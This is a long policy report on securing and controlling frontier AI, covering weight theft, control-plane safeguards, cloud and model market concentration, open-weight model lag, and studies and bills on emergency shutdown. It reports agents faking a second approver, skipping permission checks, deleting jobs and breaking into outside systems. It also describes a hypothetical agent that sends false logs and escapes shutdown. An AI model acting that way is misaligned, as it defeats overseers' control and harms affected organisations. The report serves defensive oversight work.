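Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the weights are large. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the network allows only 10 megabits per second to leave, the same transfer takes more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. A thief might shorten the transfer by compressing the file or using several routes at once, and the limit does not stop somebody from carrying out a storage device. It also slows the developer's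 own transfers of weights to a new host.

Model weights have leaked at least twice after developers gave copies to outsiders. In March 2023, somebody published Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older model. There is no publicly known case of someone stealing a leading cloud-only model's weights from its developer, though a thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

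Other reported thefts show that both outsiders and employees can reach AI companies' internal information. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had read an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Also in 2024, US prosecutors accused a Google engineer of copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems over about a year. Neither case involved weights, but the Google case fits Nevo and colleagues' concern about staff with authorised access.

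Better safeguards on the public service may make stealing the model more attractive. Anthropic expects customer checks, longer record-keeping and defences against distillation to make it harder to get a powerful model's abilities through its API, which leaves the weights as a more tempting target. It also expects security to become harder as it adds computing centres whose operators vary in experience. Its safety policy calls for ambitious, possibly unconventional security projects before its models reach a higher threshold of research ability. thezvi considers these plans useful but inadequate, and notes that even sufficient security against theft would not prevent other dangers, such as concentration of power and loss of control over AI.

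### Protecting the control plane

An operator can divide its service into several control planes, such as one per region, so that a bad instruction sent to one leaves the others working. Claude on Bedrock already has some of this separation because Amazon runs it separately. Anthropic cannot directly change the settings in Amazon's accounts, but a fault in a version that Anthropic supplies could still affect both services. The main drawback of dividing a service is that staff have to protect and update more systems. They have to deploy an urgent filter several times, and one region may be left with an old version.

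Requiring a second person to approve each change would probably have stopped the first Grok incident, if the software had enforced the rule. It helps less against mistakes that look reasonable to everybody, such as the training change to GPT-4o. The rule also works only if the two accounts belong to different people. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 122 times on several models with reduced safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet without permission. ai.rud.is reports that in the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to somebody else's software and used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A control plane therefore has to verify that approvers are separate people, for instance with hardware keys they carry.

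Digital signatures let a server check that a change came from an approved source and that nobody altered it on the way. They could have protected against one part of the July incident at OpenAI, when agents replaced a trusted software package in an internal store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that another task ran that version. But a signature does not show that a change is good, and an intruder with the signing key can approve anything. The operator therefore has to guard the key and replace it regularly. Replacing it can cause an outage, as Microsoft found.

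In a staged rollout, engineers first apply a change to a small share of traffic and look for problems before extending it. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, and its filter normally blocks 0.05% of them, the rate in Cunningham and colleagues' trial. A new version that receives 1% of the traffic should block about 50 requests on the first day. If it blocks none, something is almost certainly wrong. But if only one block in a hundred concerns biological weapons, engineers would expect one such block every two days, so they could easily miss the loss of that part of the filter.

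Test requests can cover this gap. An operator can send the live service a set of forbidden questions every few minutes and raise an alarm if any gets through. Such tests could have revealed Anthropic's missing biology classifiers on the first day if someone had run them on the contractor platforms. The operator has to test every route that people or programs use to reach the model, and the Google outage shows that the tests have to cover changes to settings and policies as well as new code.

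Staging also slows repairs. If a new filter spends six hours at 1% of traffic and six more at 10%, most customers wait 12 hours for it, which is a long time if attackers are already using the jailbreak it blocks. An operator could let emergency changes skip the stages if they only tighten a filter, and require the full process for changes that loosen one. Tightening can still do harm, for example by blocking a hospital's legitimate questions, but the operator can reverse it quickly.

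AI agents now need some of the same restrictions as staff. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start further agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted many other jobs, which led staff to discover the agents. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

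Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also announced wider monitoring of agents inside the company and work on controls to stop employees accidentally running them with weaker safeguards. An agent that can delete jobs or change a live filter within seconds may do damage before monitoring catches it, so the permission check has to come before the action, and the agent must be unable to turn it off.

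## How few companies hold the controls, and who depends on them

The damage from a faulty or malicious change depends on how many customers share the control plane it passes through. Providers don't publish that number, so the nearest substitute is market share, which differs a lot between cloud companies, owners of AI chips and model developers.

### Clouds, chips and developers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive a little over 60% of what businesses worldwide spend on cloud infrastructure. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their combined share at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, when Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that over the following year Google gained three points and Amazon lost three, while the market grew to $168 billion a quarter. That gives Amazon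 about 26% and Google about 16%. Microsoft still has roughly a fifth, judging by Azure's annual sales rate of $133 billion in Haranas (2026), *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives a combined share of 67% for the previous quarter, which does not fit these figures and may refer to a narrower market.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The worldwide cloud market scores about 1,400 (26² + 20² + 16² for the three largest companies, plus a little for the many smaller ones). The British market is more concentrated. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, found that AWS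 and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of customers' spending, according to BTW Media (2025). Those two shares alone give a score of at least 1,800.

Model developers may be even more concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models through APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, which gives a concentration score of about 2,800. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which could bias its estimate. Anthropic's share on OpenRouter was only about a fifth in June 2026, but that figure measures tokens rather than spending, so a token from a cheap model counts as much as one from an expensive model.

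Cloud market shares include work unrelated to AI, such as payroll and film streaming. The research group Epoch AI measures AI computing capacity by counting chips and converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022. Three quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed itself. The others depend mostly on Nvidia, which in turn depends on them because four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. The hardware is also concentrated in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 went there and about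 10% went to China.

A large market share gives a company different powers at each layer. Developers and cloud companies can interfere with a model that is already running, but Nvidia normally has no control over chips it has already sold. It can decide who gets new chips, though that takes months to have much effect.

Owning chips is also different from running frontier models. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading developers, though their share could rise quickly. When another company serves a developer's models, the developer may not control the machines they run on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that how it counts such arrangements could change its estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity by 10–25%, which gives a rough idea of how much of their business runs on other companies' machines.

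Google fills more of these roles than any other company. It designs chips, sells cloud services and develops the Gemini models, and it has invested in Anthropic, whose models it also sells. Amazon designs chips, runs the largest cloud and has released its own open-weight model, Ergo. Amazon was Anthropic's investor, host and competitor when its warning led to the June suspension. Model developers are also moving into infrastructure. Haranas reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, and TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* had already named OpenAI among the fastest-growing smaller providers.

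### Dependence and switching

Spending figures do not show what would stop working if a supplier's service failed. A bank could manage for a week without a model that drafts emails, but might not manage for an hour without one that screens payments for fraud.

The best official evidence comes from British finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms about AI in 2024. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named, and the top three model providers for 44% of the model providers. Almost half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because somebody else had built it. The survey is now two years old, and it counted mentions of suppliers but did not measure how long a firm could work without them.

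The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider in a year. National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* describes technical and commercial barriers to switching, as well as Microsoft software licences that put AWS and Google at a disadvantage. Companies that have built on one cloud's databases and login system have to rewrite software to move, and may have to pay to take their data out. The low switching rate could also mean that customers are content. Microsoft and AWS rejected the findings, according to IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’*.

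The CMA has responded mildly so far. On 31 July 2025, the final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to set binding rules for them. In 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services and planned a status investigation covering only Microsoft's productivity software. The law firm Steptoe considers this reasonable because no single company has a monopoly in the cloud. The EU has gone further on switching. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers leave and bans switching charges from January 2027.

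Changing models is technically much easier. When Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the programmer Simon Willison could use it through an existing tool by typing a new address and model name (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Many services accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced. But a large organisation also has to test its prompts on the new model, get legal and security approval, and perhaps retrain people. A Menlo survey from July 2025 suggests that few teams switch provider: 11% had done so in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider.

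Financial regulators have started to supervise the suppliers themselves. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and insurers must record their technology suppliers and plan how they would leave important ones. In November 2025 European regulators named 19 suppliers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The regulators can now inspect these suppliers and fine any that do not cooperate. None of the 19 was a company whose main business was developing AI models. The UK has had similar powers since January 2025 but had not applied them to any company by the time of the AWS outage that October. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government why.

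Supervisors of this kind mostly check whether a supplier can recover from a failure. They might not count it as a failure if a model stays online but has a faulty filter or gives worse answers.

### Backups with a common weakness

Suppose a company uses Claude and keeps an OpenAI model as a backup. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal to rent computing power from AWS, which is also one of Anthropic's main hosts. A fault at AWS might therefore affect both developers, and the company would have trouble finding this out in advance because developers rarely say which data centre handles a given request. Both developers are also subject to US law.

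| Backup | If the developer withdraws its model | If the main cloud fails | If the US bars its developers from serving foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on a second cloud | No help | Works | No help |
| Another US developer's model on the same cloud | Works | No help | No help |
| Another US developer's model on a second cloud | Works | Works | No help |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Works | Works | Works |

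Keeping Claude on a second cloud would have been useless in June, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere.

A hosted backup may also run out of capacity when many customers need it at once. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it ran out of computing capacity. That demand came from enthusiasm for a new product, but if a large developer went offline, many more customers could arrive within an hour. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights that month, which would let other companies host the model and make it less dependent on Moonshot's servers.

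McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, says that organisations need a plan for a shutdown. A useful plan probably includes testing replacement models on the organisation's own tasks, always sending a small share of real work to the backup, and listing the jobs that staff can do by hand. Without regular testing, the organisation may discover during an outage that its prompts no longer work on the backup model.

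### Sovereign clouds and local copies

European governments worry most about the last column of the table. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. By the autumn the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source package. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

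Cloud companies responded by offering "sovereign" versions of their services. AWS opened one in Germany in January 2026, separate from its other regions and designed to keep working if it loses contact with them. It still belongs to Amazon, which must obey US orders. In France, a company controlled by the defence firm Thales runs Google's cloud software itself. A US order could not easily shut down the French machines, but it could stop their software updates, much as Anthropic could decline to send the Pentagon a new version of Claude.

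A sovereign cloud also needs a model to run. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced a service for the German public sector that would run OpenAI's models in SAP's Delos Cloud, which uses Microsoft's technology. The data would stay in Germany, but the service would depend on two American companies for its software. Domestic models avoid this dependence. France has the developer Mistral, and Swiss universities published the weights of their model Apertus in 2025. The EU also aims to raise €20 billion for large AI computing centres. But so far the best open-weight models are Chinese and American. A European ministry can run one of them without the developer's permission, but it relies on foreign developers for a better one.

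Small hosts may be less secure than the large clouds they replace, since few can afford round-the-clock security staff or a team that looks for unknown flaws. In an invented example, one large provider serves 1,000 customers and has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, while ten small providers serve 100 customers each, each with a 3% chance. On average, breaches affect ten customers a year in the first case and 30 in the second. But a breach of the large provider exposes all 1,000 customers at once, which is practically impossible with ten independent small providers. Splitting the market makes sense only if simultaneous failures are much worse than the same number of separate ones. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, which take over each other's work in an emergency, but less so for companies that write advertisements.

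Running one of the largest models as a backup is expensive. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. Loading it requires at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the backup costs about $280,000 a year even if nobody uses it. Renting a second model by the token is far cheaper, but the customer then depends on a host again. Many organisations could accept a weaker backup. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

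### How much of the frontier the controls reach

Good open-weight models help customers who fear a shutdown, but they also limit central control to part of the field. Researchers usually express how much it covers as a lag, the time since a closed model first matched the performance of today's best open model.

Raschka (2026) used an index that combines several benchmarks in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

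Epoch AI measures cybersecurity ability with a separate index built from tests of hacking skill. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in mid-October. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests. Part of the gap was also time that had passed since GLM-5.3 came out, because CAISI had published an assessment of it by 17 September.

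| What the comparison measures | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Hacking skill, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking skill, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, depending on the test | 4–7 months |

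The July figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models itself. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured lag of open models behind closed ones can vary by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. However, Willison reports a different index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro came ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only one closed model. All of these figures exclude unreleased models.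 Including them would lengthen the lag, though customers cannot use them.

The figures for Fable 5 show that control over a hosted model may limit access to an ability only briefly. On 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, anyone could download a model that scored higher on Raschka's index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 at hacking three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. The US government had required a licence for Mythos 5 in June on national security grounds, and within five months a Chinese company had made a similar model available to everyone.

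Uren (2026) was premature in arguing in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. CAISI found GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The argument has since become much stronger for the June generation of models, but newer closed models have moved ahead again. Central control always covers the newest few months of progress, but any particular ability only until an open-weight developer catches up.

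How useful those months are depends on what defenders do with them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to use them. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to everyone about five months later. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to make this comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

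Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in the browser's code but not yet sent to users. The model used them to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. A six-month lead may be enough for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but it does little for hospital equipment that stays in service for ten years.

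Most people and many companies lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so they use hosted copies and remain subject to central control, including whatever safeguards the host applies. A careful attacker can instead rent machines and run a private copy, and the cost is not a great obstacle. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it matched.

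The supply of strong open-weight models also depends on a few companies. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a hosted service for its first 12 days and could have kept it that way. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights, open-weight models would start to fall further behind.

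## Studies and bills on emergency shutdown

The operator of a hosted model can normally stop it by switching off the service. An emergency shutdown, or kill switch, is a prepared way of doing this quickly. Several studies examine harder cases, in which the operator refuses to act, does not respond or has lost control of some copies. In the US, lawmakers have proposed requiring companies to keep a working kill switch, and one bill would let the government order them to use it.

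### Levels of intervention

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares emergency shutdown of AI with the systems in refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions. An AI system has no single equivalent, but people can interrupt it through its software, network connections or hardware, either narrowly or broadly at each level.

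| Where to intervene | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Close one account | Close the API to everyone | The company running the service |
| Agent software (the "harness" that lets a model take actions) | Block one program from using the model | Block every such program | The company running the service, or the software's maker |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses | The data centre or internet providers |
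| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | The data centre's operator |

A provider can fairly easily stop someone who misuses a commercial model through an ordinary account by closing the account or blocking the address. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a test without its operator noticing may require companies that have never worked together to take several broad actions at once. Feldgoise and colleagues write that before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry out that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

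Disconnecting a single chip would rarely stop a large model, since the service can move the work to other chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes a similar point about servers. It also describes companies trying layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

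Automation would save the hours that staff lost in July while deciding whether an alert mattered, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive. If a monitor checked 100,000 agent tasks a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would make 100 mistakes a day. That is tolerable if each mistake ends a single task, but not if each one takes the whole service offline. A company could reasonably let software stop single tasks automatically but have a person confirm anything larger.

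### The six-step ladder

In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine how US authorities could stop an AI system that nobody controls. They take their definition of loss of control from the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which treats the problem as one for emergency planners. The report defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This excludes deliberate misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the authorities can still order an owner to act.

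The responses form a ladder, with the most precise and least costly at the top of the table.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its logins | Developer, cloud company | It has logins that no human knows about |
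| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect the facility from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges, landlords | Officials must reach many private companies, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
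| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the system moves to computers abroad |

Events in 2026 lend some support to the doubts about the upper steps. In July, even on its own machines, OpenAI had to remove accounts its agents had created, and it missed one version of the model.

The fifth step may fail if even one connection stays open. In a hypothetical example, a data centre has ten network links, each run by a different company, and each company has a 95% chance of cutting its link within an hour of being asked. If the companies act independently, the chance that all ten links are cut within the hour is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

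Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might reach the last step. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to act. The system may have turned the company's logins and monitoring against it. People may fail to agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge, so it would be wrong to estimate the risk by multiplying four small probabilities together.

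In a deliberately modest example, a developer licenses a closed model to a medium-sized firm, which retrains it as an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data centre (a building where many companies rent space). Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new logins under the firm's genuine billing account, demands payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs. The developer has a contract with the firm but no technical control over the agent.

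This scenario depends on the developer giving the firm a working copy of the model. If the firm had used the developer's API instead, the ladder would probably have ended at the third step. But a firm can now reach the same position without a licence by renting machines and running a strong open-weight model. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped copy could be in many more places, most of them smaller and less conspicuous than the sites where developers train models.

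### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts, and the grid is "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules did not foresee having to disconnect an industrial site suddenly because something happening inside its computers was affecting people thousands of miles away. A judge might eventually order a disconnection, but few courts could hear a case in the minutes it could take the agent to copy itself elsewhere over a fast connection.

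Some of the equipment needed to disconnect data centres quickly may already exist. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to be able to disconnect from the grid when power runs short. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, so using it against an AI system would raise the kind of legal question that Colgan and colleagues worry about.

Even an immediate and lawful order might not stop the machines. When a data centre loses grid power, batteries take over at once and generators start soon afterwards, without any human decision. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup supplies almost simultaneously, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.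 Many sites store enough diesel for a day or more, and some new AI data centres generate their own electricity from gas.

Someone inside the building has a much better chance of shutting the computers down. Many data centres have an emergency power-off button for firefighters, which disconnects the computers from both the grid and the batteries. A government that wants a physical way to shut down AI models would therefore probably do better to get the data centre's staff to cooperate, or have a quick way to compel them, than to call the utility. In a colocation building, though, cutting all the power would also switch off other tenants' machines, possibly including a hospital's.

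A power cut is most useful against a system that is dangerous but still confined to known machines. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order. Their study covers only US law and facilities and does not assess model-level controls. It therefore does not conflict with the June suspension, when officials never needed to find the machines because Anthropic controlled the service and complied.

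### Global options and the lack of a drill

If copies had spread around the world, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. A pulse strong enough to destroy computers would probably also disable much of the equipment that keeps people alive. An internet shutdown would cut off the staff trying to coordinate the response. Specialised tools would do less damage if they worked, but their makers would have to be sure they could control them. Because none of these is a tolerable last resort, there is a strong reason to make the earlier steps work.

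Most of this is desk research, which works well for finding missing legal powers, because a careful reading of the law can show whether any official may order a disconnection. Desk research is much less useful for predicting how long a shutdown would take, whether staff would obey an unfamiliar order at night, or how many copies of a model a search would miss.

No government or company appears to have published results from a live exercise in which outsiders timed how long it took to shut down a frontier model and its hidden copies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, held a tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024 with more than 50 experts from government and industry. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through their response without disconnecting anything. This can reveal, for example, that two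 agencies each expected the other to act. The June suspension and OpenAI's July containment provide better evidence because they were real events, but in both cases the company had full access to the machines and wanted to comply.

Refineries test their emergency systems at regular intervals, because a valve that has not moved for years may stick. A comparable AI drill could use a harmless agent on rented machines. One team would place copies in several data centres and create spare logins, and a second team would have to find and stop the copies without advance warning. The organisers would record the time taken to detect the agent, reach a decision and stop the last copy, along with the number of copies missed. The drill would be easier than a real emergency because a harmless agent would not try to outwit the defenders, so a team that needed two days to stop it would be unlikely to stop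 a hostile one in an hour.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a House bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. The bill applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others as a hosted service or through an API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It might therefore impose duties on AWS for the models it runs on Bedrock, as well as on their developers.

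The revenue test could leave a large gap. Unless it covers a developer's whole line of models, it might exempt a new model during its first months, when people know least about it. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could close the gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

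Companies would need the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider graded measures, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. These closely resemble the deployment corrections O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

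The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage;
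- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires a disaster, so the government could use the others to step in before anyone was hurt. The others are also very broad. For example, a coding agent that conceals a failed test from an automatic reviewer has arguably hidden an action from a monitor, and a large developer may see that often. The Secretary would often have grounds for some kind of order, though the response would have to be proportionate.

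The bill is a poor fit for the two incidents its sponsors cite. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) says the bill "addresses the problems" raised by the Hugging Face intrusion and by Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the bill's four kinds of incident all exclude events during structured testing, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left the test environment, but there is a separate doubt about whether the bill would apply, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not sell. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, which may explain the mismatch.

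In the Fable 5 case, people had found a way round the model's filters. Nobody reported deaths or a model pursuing its own goals, so the government would have had to stretch the definition of a loss of control. Even with the bill in force, officials might therefore have had to rely on export law again, an approach Lieu's office called awkward.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company earning $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to stop. The government could also go to court to force compliance, but that would involve the delay that Colgan and colleagues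 describe.

Supporters argue that a reliable switch would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes that let people drive cars fast. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The general idea is easy to support, though, so the figure is weak evidence of what voters think about any particular trigger for a shutdown.

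### Other proposals and their status

According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the US and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study would cause more delay. In the House, Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, has also introduced a kill switch bill.

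None of these bills had become law by 12 November, when Feldgoise and colleagues described them as proposals. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that there was essentially no time left to act before the midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on two other AI bills in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would need to be reintroduced.

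California may move sooner. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order intended to speed up independent oversight of AI and the creation of a kill switch. Such orders mainly direct state agencies, so a binding duty on developers would probably still require legislation. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

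Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. They suit a dispute over a company's legal duties better than an attack in progress, because the Commission may first gather information, evaluate the model and hold talks with the provider.

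### Objections and who should decide

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. The US already has this problem without any new law. Rozenshtein argues, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the government showed in June that it has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it. The Lieu-Moran bill would at least put the grounds for an order in writing, so a court could test the order against them. That test would be more useful if the definitions were narrower, for example if concealment counted only when it was connected to a serious danger.

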